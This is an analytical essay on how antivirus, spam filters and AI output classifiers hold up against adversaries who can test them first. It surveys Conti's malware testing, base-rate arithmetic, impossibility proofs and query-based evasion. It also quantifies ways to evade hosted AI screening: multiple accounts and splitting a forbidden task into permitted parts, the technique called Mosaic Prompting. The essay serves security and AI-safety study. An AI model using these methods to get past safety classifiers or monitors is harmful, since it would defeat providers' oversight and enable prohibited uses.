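# How well detection tools hold up when the customer running them wants to evade them

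## Who runs the detector, and what that gives an adversary

A detector is any tool that sorts items into allowed and forbidden. Antivirus programs sort files, content filters sort posts and images, and newer tools sort the questions people ask AI systems and the answers they get. Vendors sell most of these tools to almost anyone who pays, including some of the people the tools are meant to stop. A malware author buys an antivirus licence, scans his own program, and edits it until the scanner no longer flags it. He then sends it to someone who runs the same product.

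Criminal groups pay staff to test malware against security products. Conti, a ransomware group of 65 to somewhat over 100 people, encrypted companies' files and charged for the key. Krebs on Security (2022), working from the group's leaked chats, reported that it budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security and antivirus tools, partly to guard its own network and partly to see how many products flagged its malware. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* describes "crypters", who rewrote the malware's code without changing what it did, and "testers", who ran the result against security products. Conti had to buy at least one product through a third party, at a hefty premium. Jones, of Sophos, notes in *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers* that the group also tried to buy licences from his company and failed.

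### Three situations

What a paying customer gains depends on where the detector runs and whom it watches.

In a *rehearsal*, the customer tests on his own copy of the detector and attacks someone else's installation. Malware authors do this with antivirus programs and with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records a computer's behaviour, reports it to the vendor or to the customer's console, and can block it. Nothing a malware author does to his own copy alters the victim's, but what he learns from it applies to the victim's copy to the extent that the two are alike.

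In *hosted screening*, the provider runs the detector on its own servers to monitor the customer. Anyone who pays for a commercial AI model is monitored this way, even if they never ask for anything forbidden.

In *local screening*, the detector also monitors the customer, but it runs on his machine or under his settings. Examples include a safety filter that ships with an open-weight model (an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download) and software that scans pictures on a phone before they leave the device.

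### How a detector reaches its verdict

The oldest method is the signature, a stored pattern that identifies a known malicious item. It may be a sequence of bytes or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. *FDM* (2026), a paper on building malware detectors, lists the steps in making a signature: the vendor classifies a sample, analyses it, writes the signature, verifies it, adds it to a database and pushes an update to customers' machines. Because the vendor needs a sample to start from, a program that no vendor has seen has no signature of its own. An exact hash also stops matching after any change to the file, so many vendors use fuzzy hashes as well. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) explains that vendors compute these over chunks of a file, so that a slightly altered copy still resembles the original.

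Heuristic detection looks for generally suspicious traits. *A Brief Study of Computer Network Security Technologies* (2024) defines it as using an algorithm to examine a file without running it. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does while it runs. It can catch malware whose file resembles nothing on record, but only after the program has started.

A classifier is a detector that uses a trained model. Its developers train the model on many labeled examples, and it learns which combinations of features go with the label "forbidden". Unlike a signature, which either matches or doesn't, the model gives each new item a score, and whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold above which an item counts as forbidden.

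Commercial products run these methods in sequence. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) describes the usual order on a customer's computer. Blocklists and signatures come first because they are rarely wrong when they match, followed by trained classifiers that read the file without running it, and then behavioural analysis. Each stage handles what the previous one could not settle. EDR moves part of this work to the vendor's servers. In the system that *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes, sensors on the customer's machines send those servers a continuous stream of events, and behavioural rules there turn some events into alerts. The customer sees the alerts but not how they are produced, so an EDR licence does not give the customer the whole detector.

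AI providers build their detectors from the same components. An output classifier is a separate model that checks an AI system's output as it is produced and blocks forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic that checks the answer together with the question. The first stage uses the AI model's internal calculations to score every exchange as the model writes, which takes very little compute. If the score passes a threshold, a second model that needs more compute also scores the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the first stage, 0.45 for the second). Over a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

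### What the customer can see and change

Researchers classify attackers by what they know about a model and what access they have to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit items and read the results. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Query access is the ability to submit items to a detector that someone else runs and see the verdict.

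If the detector returns a score, the customer can tell whether an edit helped even when the item still fails. With only a yes or no, he has to find the boundary by trial and error, which is slower, though Vassilev and colleagues describe working methods for both cases.

The usual position in each situation is as follows, though products differ:

| | Rehearsal | Hosted screening | Local screening |
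|---|---|---|---|
| See the verdict | Yes | Usually, as a refusal or a broken-off answer | Yes |
| See a score | With some products | Rarely | Yes, if he can read the classifier's output |
| Repeat without limit | Yes, while the copy keeps working | Only until the provider limits or closes the account | Yes |
| Inspect the code | The part on his machine, not the vendor's servers | No | Yes with open weights; harder with a closed scanner |
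| Change the threshold | On his own copy, where the product has such a setting | No | Yes, where the settings are his |
| Switch it off | On his own copy, which does not help against the victim | No | Often |
| Who observes his attempts | Nobody, if the copy sends no reports; otherwise the vendor | The provider, every time | Nobody, unless the software reports back |

The last row, offline testing, probably matters most, because the main attraction of a rehearsal is being able to try variants against one's own copy without the vendor seeing anything. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target*, an EDR vendor's account of attacks on itself, distinguishes two kinds of access a criminal might get. Unmonitored access to the agent (the part installed on each computer) lets him test whether his malware works and look for ways around the product. Access to the administrative console lets him disable protections,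 change configurations and suppress detections, so he doesn't need to rehearse if the console belongs to a victim.

A vendor can respond to some misuse by revoking access, as SentinelOne does when it finds unusual patterns of console use. This cuts a leaked agent off from the wider platform and makes it less useful to whoever holds it. Revocation works best against stolen or resold access. The ransomware group Nitrogen, by the same account, impersonated real companies and bought official licences through small resellers that did few checks, so it looked like an ordinary customer. Criminals who don't want to hold licences can use a counter-antivirus service, which scans files with many engines and doesn't share the results with vendors. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck as one of the largest of these services.

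A customer who downloads a filter along with its parameters has most of the access that researchers often assume an attacker would not have. Vassilev and colleagues say white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are studied mainly to test a system against the worst case. The customer's access is strictly grey-box, since he seldom has the training data, but it is close to that worst case. Running a detector locally does not always give the user control of it. NIST, in its 2013 guide to preventing malware incidents, says that users should not be able to disable or delete antivirus software or alter its critical settings. An employer who follows that advice keeps control of the antivirus program on an employee's laptop, but the owner of a private computer has no administrator above him.

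### Two error rates and a base rate

Vendors and researchers describe a detector by its detection rate, the share of forbidden items in a test set that it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags. These rates alone don't determine the chance that a particular alarm is real, which also depends on how common forbidden items are.

Take a service that handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. The operator gets roughly 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 is genuine. In general, if b is the share of harmful items, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

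share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With b at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A detector that caught every harmful request (d = 100%) would produce one more true alarm a day and leave the proportion of true alarms at about 1%. Cutting f by a factor of 100 would reduce false alarms to 10 a day and make nearly half of all alarms true.

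Axelsson made this argument for network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care when one went off. No one had run the experiment on security staff, but his evidence from power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

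False alarms limit how strict an operator can make the detector. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more innocent ones, which make up nearly all of the traffic. So the operator tends to decide first how many false alarms the business can tolerate, and then accepts the resulting detection rate. Cunningham and colleagues took roughly this approach to compare classifiers, setting each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations and then measuring how well it resisted attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's earlier system, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. At a million requests a day, that increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues say that the added refusals and a 23% increase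 in computing cost limited the system's viability.

In the two-stage design, the first stage only escalates exchanges to the second, so it can flag far more of them than a detector that refuses outright. At the measured rates, it would escalate 55,000 of a million exchanges, and the system would refuse 500. If 10 of the million were harmful, at least 490 of those refusals would still be mistakes.

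Base rates also limit the provider's advantage in hosted screening. The provider sees every attempt, but an adversary's failures are mixed in with a thousand false alarms. Counting alarms by account helps, though less than it would if false positives were random. If they were, at a rate of 0.1% per request, a customer who sent 100 innocent requests would almost never trigger five alarms, while someone who tried 30 versions of a forbidden request against a detector that catches 90% of them would trigger about 27. But a toxicologist's honest questions probably trigger the same classifier repeatedly, and from the log alone she may look much like someone practising evasion.

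### An adversary who picks his item after the verdict

A detection rate is the share of a fixed set of items that the detector catches in a single run. A customer who wants to evade the detector submits an item, reads the verdict, changes the item and submits it again. He needs only one malicious program that works and gets past the detector, so he doesn't care what share of them it catches overall.

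How much protection a detection rate gives depends on who sees the adversary's failed attempts. As a rough illustration, suppose each new variant had an independent 90% chance of being caught. After 22 variants, the chance that at least one had passed would be about 90%. At a 99% detection rate, he would need about 230 variants to reach the same chance. In a rehearsal, 230 scans take him some time and nobody else knows about them. In hosted screening, the provider would have nearly all of those failures on record under his account. In local screening, he may not need to try variants at all if he can turn the detector off.

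Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an adversary's chances. Variants of one program tend to share its behaviour, so a behavioural rule that catches the first may catch all 230. But an adversary who learns from each verdict does better than chance. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically evade trained classifiers in fewer than 1,000 queries. Much of that research concerns images, which can be changed slightly almost anywhere, whereas an edited program still has to run. They note that methods designed for images often produce unusable results on security data. Real adversaries do not seem to need such methods, however. In one case they cite, researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had doctored to evade it, using simple image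 edits with no sign of optimisation. That count excludes any doctored pages that the detector passed with confidence.

Test results also depend on which samples the tester chooses. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* criticises earlier research for testing behavioural detectors without considering their place in the chain of detection tools. In use, these detectors mainly receive programs that signatures and file classifiers could not settle, which are a harder mix than malware in general. NIST's 2013 guide similarly described antivirus products as highly effective against known malware but much less effective against malware tailored to its target. The guide is poor evidence about current products because trained classifiers have spread since then, but a program edited until the product stops detecting it is about as tailored as malware can be. Vassilev and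 colleagues therefore want defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

Vendors also keep changing every stage of the detection chain, so a new signature or a retrained classifier can later catch a malware family that evaded detection at first. What the malware author learns from his own copy applies to the version he tested, and he has to use it before the victim's copy changes.

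## What theory proves about an adversary who can test first

### No detector is free of errors

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, a computer scientist who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that alters other programs so that they carry a copy of it, which need not be exact. His proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

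1. Suppose a detector D can read any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program P that contains D and begins by running D on P's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops. It never infects anything, so the answer was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program, so that answer was wrong too.

P scans itself with a copy of the detector, D, and attacks only if the scan comes back clean, which automates the test a malware author runs before an attack. To write P, its author needs a copy of D that he can build into another program. A customer with antivirus software on his own machine has something close to that, but a customer who sends requests to a provider's server does not. The proof holds regardless of who has a copy, because it requires only that such a program be possible.

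*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) proves that some viruses have no perfect detector, even when a vendor has a sample, has enough time to study it, and needs to detect only that virus. In the paper's example, each copy of the virus first runs a test routine on its own code. If the routine returns "true", the copy stops. Otherwise it spreads and gives the new copy a randomly generated routine, which could be any program, including the detector a vendor has written for this virus. When a copy's routine is that detector, the detector misjudges the copy. If it flags the copy, the copy never spreads, so it isn't an instance of the virus and the flag is a false alarm. If it passes the copy, the copy spreads, and the detector has missed an instance of the virus.

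Cohen had shown that for every detector there is some virus it gets wrong. Chess and White went further and found a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even if detectors are allowed to return "true" for programs infected with some other virus.

Chess and White thought that these results had little immediate effect on real virus detection. Flagging the copy that stops is technically a false alarm, but no user would object, because the copy is nearly identical to programs that do spread and has never been on anyone's computer. Users want a detector that catches the working copies of a virus and flags almost none of the innocent programs that people have. Neither proof rules out such a detector, and Chess and White suggested that theorists try to define it formally.

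Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, adds that a detector can easily avoid missing viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. He also notes that the proofs concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, but this is impractical because a computer with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states.

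Cohen and Evans differ somewhat on behavioural detection. Cohen argued that watching what a program does doesn't solve the detection problem. By his definition, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, is a virus if it compiles a new version of itself, and it does so only on certain inputs. To predict an infection, a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance, which he had just proved impossible to do without error. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that disrupts malicious actions as they happen could not be perfect. He thinks the difficulty is defining "malicious" precisely enough to stop all of those actions without breaking useful programs. The two claims are compatible because Evans's monitor only has to react correctly to actions as they happen, without predicting them as Cohen required.

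Neither impossibility proof shows how often a detector must fail. A detector that was wrong about one program in a trillion would be consistent with both. The proofs also don't show how much work it takes to find a program the detector gets wrong, which is what matters to a customer who wants to evade it. Cohen commented on this informally, writing that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme and any particular scheme can be circumvented by some virus. He also considered an alarm that goes off when some rare activity passes a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, so Cohen suggested a threshold that adapts and is therefore hard to learn.

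### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats detection as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier chooses a rule for sorting items. Adversary can alter his malicious items before Classifier sees them, but every alteration has a cost, and he gains a fixed amount when an altered item gets through. He looks for the lowest-cost alteration that works and makes it only if the cost is less than the gain. A spammer, for instance, won't change his message so much that it no longer sells the product.

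Dalvi and colleagues worked this out for naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. Naive Bayes gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer has to get the total under the threshold while changing the message as little as possible. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that he knows every weight, which is roughly the position of a customer who can inspect his own copy of the filter.

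The test of the model used messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. Before the spammer changed anything, the filter missed 94 of the 481 and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate messages. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer could only add words. Each added word took 1 point from his score, and each spam message that got through added 20. The unchanged filter then missed all 481 spam messages, so its detection rate fell from about 80% to zero.

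Dalvi and colleagues then built a classifier that takes the spammer's strategy into account. For each message that looks innocent, it computes which spam messages the spammer would have disguised this way and how likely those are. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, so it fully recovered the original performance. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

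The recovery is impressive, but it depends on assumptions that favor the classifier. The new classifier knew the spammer's costs and method exactly, and the spammer believed he was still facing the old filter. A customer who can test the new version would soon discover the change. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding game, the classifier's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail until the retrained filter treated them as signs of spam, and then he stopped. Once he stopped, the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail, and he started using them again.

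### Counting the queries

Most adversaries don't know a filter's weights and have to experiment. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many experiments they need. In their model, the adversary can submit any item and learn whether the classifier calls it malicious. He starts with one item that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. He also has an ideal item, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and a cost function a(x) that measures how much worse any other item x would serve him. The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier c is

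MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all items x that c passes

A family of classifiers is "ACRE learnable" (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds an item with this minimal cost in a polynomial number of queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, rather than multiplying with each added feature. If the method only gets within a factor k of the minimal cost, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

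The main result concerns linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose the features are continuous and the adversary wants to minimize a weighted sum of the changes he makes. He can get as close as he likes to the smallest sum that evades detection, using polynomially many queries. He first estimates the classifier's relative weights by seeing how far he must move each feature before the classification changes. He then needs to change only one feature, the one whose classifier weight is largest relative to its weight in his sum, because changing any other would add at least as much to the sum for the same reduction in score.

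The problem is harder when features are only present or absent, as words are. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But the adversary doesn't need to know which features matter. If all changes are equally undesirable to him, he can start from the item that passes and keep removing changes, or replacing two with one, until no further step of either kind gets past the detector. He always ends up with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

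A test of this attack used two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, both set strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate email. The simulated spammer learned the filters' verdicts by sending messages to a test account and could change only words from a list he might plausibly guess.

| Words on the list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
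| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the messages the adversary found were within 17% of the minimal cost, and none was more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which he never found a first feature that mattered, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, another linear filter.

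A "polynomial" number of queries can still be very large. At one query a second, someone with his own copy of the filter could run 261,000 in about three days, but someone using a provider's test account would leave 261,000 messages on the provider's record. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say knowledge of the domain can cut the number of queries significantly.

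They also describe a classifier against which queries don't help. It passes exactly two items and blocks everything else. The adversary knows one of them, but the other would serve him better. He can find it only by luck or by trying an exponential number of items, because every wrong guess gets the same answer. A company that lets its computers run only a short list of approved programs is close to this extreme. An antivirus vendor or an AI provider can't do the same, because its customers expect it to pass nearly everything.

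*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a much larger family. A convex-inducing classifier divides all possible items into two sets, at least one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Examples include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag whatever falls outside it. If the total change to an item is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to its features, an adversary can evade any classifier in this family with a total change within any chosen margin of the minimum, using polynomially many queries.

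The method narrows the range that could contain the minimal cost. Suppose the adversary has a passing item that costs him 1,000 and knows that no item costing less than 1 will pass. Seven rounds of search bring him within 10% of the minimum, although each round may take many queries if there are many features.

The adversary can evade a classifier without mapping its boundary. The number of queries needed to map a general convex boundary grows exponentially with the number of features, but he needs only one item that the classifier passes as harmless and that is close to the one he wanted to use. So even if a vendor keeps its model secret and is right that nobody could reconstruct it from its verdicts, the tool may still be easy to evade.

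Nelson and colleagues assume that the classifier stays fixed, always gives the same answer to the same item, and accepts any query. They also assume that the adversary knows which features it uses and can submit any combination of them. They don't consider whether his queries would give him away, though they note that many real attackers would have to care about that. An offline copy of a file classifier fits the assumptions about the classifier fairly well, at least between updates. The assumptions about the adversary fit less well, because some combinations of features correspond to no working program. The classifiers that screen AI output are neural networks, and the theorem doesn't cover them because neither side of a neural network's boundary has to be convex, but that isn't evidence that they are harder to evade. Lowd and Meek had left open what happens with noisy or frequently retrained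 classifiers, and asked whether knowing how to defeat a classifier today would be of any use tomorrow.

### When everyone knows the rule

A related theory assumes that everyone knows the classification rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) had in mind decisions about jobs, schools and health care, where people adjust what they show the decision-maker. In their model, a player called Jury commits to a classifier, and a player called Contestant learns it and may then change his features at a cost. Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

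If Jury can predict the changes, it can allow for them. Say a lender wants to approve people with a true score of 60 or more. Each point of artificial improvement costs an applicant 1, and the loan is worth 10 to him. If the lender announces a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 will raise his score to 60 (assuming people who just break even go ahead). If it announces 70, only those who start at 60 or more will find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted.

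Hardt and colleagues found efficient learning methods that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error when costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that the cost of a change is the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point, or zero if that is negative. The lender's applicants face a cost of this kind. Hardt and colleagues also proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, no fast method is guaranteed to find even a rule that small adjustments wouldn't improve. Both hardness results concern the designer of the rule, who has to anticipate every contestant's response.

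The lender's solution works less well for malware. It relies on qualified applicants also responding to the rule and paying to reach 70. The author of an innocent program usually doesn't know that a scanner will flag it, so he doesn't change it, and a stricter threshold only produces more false alarms. The solution also works only if changes are expensive compared with what the cheater stands to gain. If a malware author can alter his program for almost nothing and expects a large ransom, no usable margin is wide enough to stop him.

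### What a risk of losing the account changes

Lowd and Meek count queries but assign no penalty to a query that fails. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as the missing lever. A provider that closes suspicious accounts uses a similar one. A small example with invented numbers shows how this affects an adversary who tests first.

Suppose a detector has a 99% chance of stopping each new variant, independently of the others. An adversary who can test offline for free needs 1/0.01 = 100 tries on average to find a variant that gets through. He discards the rest and releases that one, so the current version of the detector stops 0% of what he releases.

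Now suppose he has to test through an account, and each blocked try carries a 5% chance of losing it. Three things can happen on any try:

- The variant passes, with probability 0.01.
- The detector blocks it and he loses the account, with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495.
- The detector blocks it and he keeps the account, with probability 0.9405, in which case he tries again.

An account lasts until he either succeeds or loses it, so the chance that it ends in success is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. He therefore needs about six accounts on average. Each lasts about 17 tries, so he still needs 100 tries in total, and the risk of a ban adds only the cost of the accounts.

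In general, if p is the chance that a variant passes and q the chance that a blocked try costs him the account, the average number of accounts is

1 + (1 − p) × q / p

| Detection rate | Chance of a ban per blocked try | Average tries | Average accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 5% | 100 | 6 |
| 99% | 50% | 100 | 51 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 1,000 | 51 |

An adversary loses about the same number of accounts whether the detector misses a tenth as many variants or the provider bans ten times as readily, but he needs more tries only when the detector is better.

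False alarms limit how readily the provider can ban accounts. The service in the earlier base-rate example, with a 0.1% false positive rate, wrongly blocks about 1,000 requests a day. If it closed accounts after 5% of blocks, it would shut out about 50 innocent customers a day, and at 50% about 500. Counting blocks per account works better than banning at random. If the provider closed every account at its third blocked try, the adversary would succeed with only about 3% of accounts and would need about 34 of them. An honest customer whose requests were wrongly blocked 0.1% of the time would reach three blocks only after about 3,000 requests, though someone like the toxicologist would reach three much sooner.

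The example assumes that variants pass or fail independently. Real ones don't, for the reasons given earlier, so he may need far fewer accounts, or no number may be enough. It also assumes that the detector doesn't change while he tests and that the provider never reviews the try that passed.

The assumption that matters most is probably that every new account starts clean. Suppose the provider can link accounts, for example through payment details, and that each ban has a probability r of exposing the adversary completely, so that he loses all his accounts and can't open another. His overall chance of ever succeeding is then

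0.168 / (0.168 + 0.832 × r)

Without linking, r is zero and he eventually succeeds, using six accounts on average. If r is 20%, his chance of success is about half. If r is 100%, he has only his first account, which gives him a 17% chance. An adversary with money can afford six accounts, but good linking gives him a real chance of never succeeding.

### Whether filters on AI output can work in principle

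An AI model can write programs, so a filter that had to decide exactly which of them are malicious would face Cohen's problem again. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue that the difficulty is more general. They distinguish semantic censorship, which permits or forbids a text based on its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which is based on its form. They argue that semantic censorship of a model's output is impossible because a model that follows instructions will also follow an instruction to express its answer differently, and the meaning of the resulting text can be undecidable. They conclude that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and stop expecting better language models to solve it.

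The argument assumes that the model can carry out such instructions reliably, which becomes more realistic as models improve. It also assumes that the filter has to recover the meaning from the output alone. Some deployed filters use more information. The Anthropic system described earlier, for example, judges the answer together with the question and also uses the model's internal calculations. "Impossible" here means impossible to do without error, as it did for Cohen. An operator can withhold answers that its filter can't interpret and accept that some innocent customers will have harmless answers withheld. The undecidability result is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect filter, but it is little help in estimating what share of forbidden answers a real one will catch.

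Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make a different argument, based on limits to computing power. Encryption relies on problems that are easy to solve with a key but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to solve without one. Under standard assumptions of this sort, they prove that there are models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they find similar barriers to filtering output. The model can recover the harmful request from a prompt that the filter can't distinguish from an ordinary one, so the operator can't get around this result by refusing prompts that look strange.

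Most computer scientists accept the proof's cryptographic assumptions, but its other assumptions only partly fit deployed systems. Ball and colleagues consider a filter that is separate from the model and has only black-box access to it. Providers do prefer filters that use much less computing power than the model, as the proof assumes, because they run them on every request. But a filter that reads the model's internal calculations is no longer fully separate, and the proof doesn't directly apply to it. Ball and colleagues would presumably welcome such a filter, since they conclude that judgment has to be part of the intelligent system. The proof also shows only that such models and prompts exist, not that an ordinary customer could exploit a particular commercial model this way.

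### Forbidden results from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a customer can sometimes combine individually permitted outputs into a forbidden result, a technique they call Mosaic Prompting. This second argument doesn't depend on undecidability and seems harder to answer.

This is a known problem with databases. Suppose a company lets staff look up the total pay of any group but forbids them to look up one person's salary. An employee asks for the total pay of a ten-person team and gets $800,000. He then asks for the total without one colleague and gets $710,000. Both questions are within the rules, but he now knows that she earns $90,000. A detector that examined each question separately would flag neither, even if it caught every forbidden question.

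Splitting a task also undoes most of the protection that account bans gave in the earlier example. Suppose the customer needs 20 parts, all of them permitted, and the detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of permitted requests. The chance that all 20 pass at the first attempt is 0.999^20, or about 98%. If each block carries a 5% chance of a ban, the customer's risk of losing the account is about one in a thousand.

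Splitting up a task works only if the forbidden result can be divided into pieces that the provider's rules treat as harmless. The provider can forbid some of those pieces too, but the more ordinary uses a piece has, the more honest customers this will annoy. The customer must also know how to divide the task and combine the answers. An expert who only wants to save time can probably do this, but someone who needs the AI model precisely because he lacks that knowledge may not manage it.

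The argument also assumes that the detector judges each request separately. Many do, but a provider can instead keep a customer's history and screen the whole series. The database would have been safe if it had taken the first question into account when answering the second. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical (30 past answers have over a billion subsets), so in practice the provider has to guess which ones belong together. It can also screen requests together only if it knows they came from the same person. If a customer spreads the parts over unlinked accounts, or gets some of them from another company's model or an open-weight model on his own computer, no single provider can screen the whole series.

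## Laboratory experiments on malware detectors

Researchers install a malware detector on their own machines and try to evade it, much as malware authors do when rehearsing an attack. These experiments can show how easily someone could get malware past a product that a company uses, which a theorem about convex classifiers can't. A convincing experiment starts with a program that the detector catches and ends with an altered version that it misses. The altered version must also still work, which researchers have checked less consistently.

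### Four classes of evasion

In the simplest class of evasion, the malware author rewrites or repackages the file so that it looks different but does the same thing. This defeats signatures and often defeats classifiers that read a file without running it. It does little against behavioural detection, because the program's actions haven't changed.

A malware author can also make the code so hard to follow that heuristics and other forms of static analysis (examining a program without running it) can't establish what the program will do. Some malware also conceals its behaviour while running, for instance by acting like ordinary administrative software, which can defeat behavioural detection and EDR.

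Many vendors run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can watch what a program does. Malware that recognises a test environment stays inactive there, so the sandbox records nothing suspicious. Staying inactive doesn't defeat software that monitors the victim's own computer, because the malware has to act there to be of any use.

The remaining class is disabling or overloading the detector. It works mainly against sandboxes, behavioural detection and EDR, which need a continuous record of events. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) found that overloading a sandbox can make its behaviour reports go missing while the program keeps running.

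### Scanners that read the file

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) measured how well three commercial scanners recognised altered copies of viruses they already detected. The researchers first confirmed that Norton, McAfee and Sophos, all with updated signatures, caught eight viruses written in Visual Basic. They then used software to make simple random changes to each virus, producing between 31 and 5,592 variants of each. They had the scanners on their own machines and used only the verdicts. They counted the variants as working viruses because these kinds of changes preserve what a program does, which is weaker evidence than running the variants.

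The share of variants that each scanner missed varied widely from one virus to the next:

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Melissa | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100% | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100% | 38% |

Christodorescu and Jha warned against ranking the products by these figures. Certification laboratories at the time required scanners to catch every virus on a list of those in circulation, so a product could pass and still miss most altered copies of the same viruses.

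Christodorescu and Jha also showed that a customer can discover a scanner's signature for a virus. They compared the scanner's verdicts on many altered copies to work out which parts of the virus the signature matched. If the signature covers k of a program's n instructions, the number of scans grows at most in proportion to k × log n, so a much longer program needs only slightly more scans. When they listed the signatures in a draft of the paper, the antivirus program on one author's computer quarantined the draft as infected.

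In three of the four cases where Sophos is listed above, its signature was the entire text of the virus, and Sophos missed every variant. A signature that long almost never matches a harmless program, but a small change anywhere in the virus can prevent a match. Short signatures weren't always more robust. Norton's signature for Lucky2 covered only 6% of the virus, but Norton missed 85% of the variants.

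*Breaking the Black Box* (2026) infers the byte-level decision boundaries of real antivirus products, and *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026) proposes a way to protect the detection knowledge in antivirus products.

A vendor might respond to the 2004 results by analysing what the code does rather than how it is written. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested this approach in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They built a tool that rewrites a finished program so that an analyser can't easily tell which instruction comes next or which data the program is using. One version inserts instances of an NP-hard problem that an analyser would have to solve to determine exactly what the code does.

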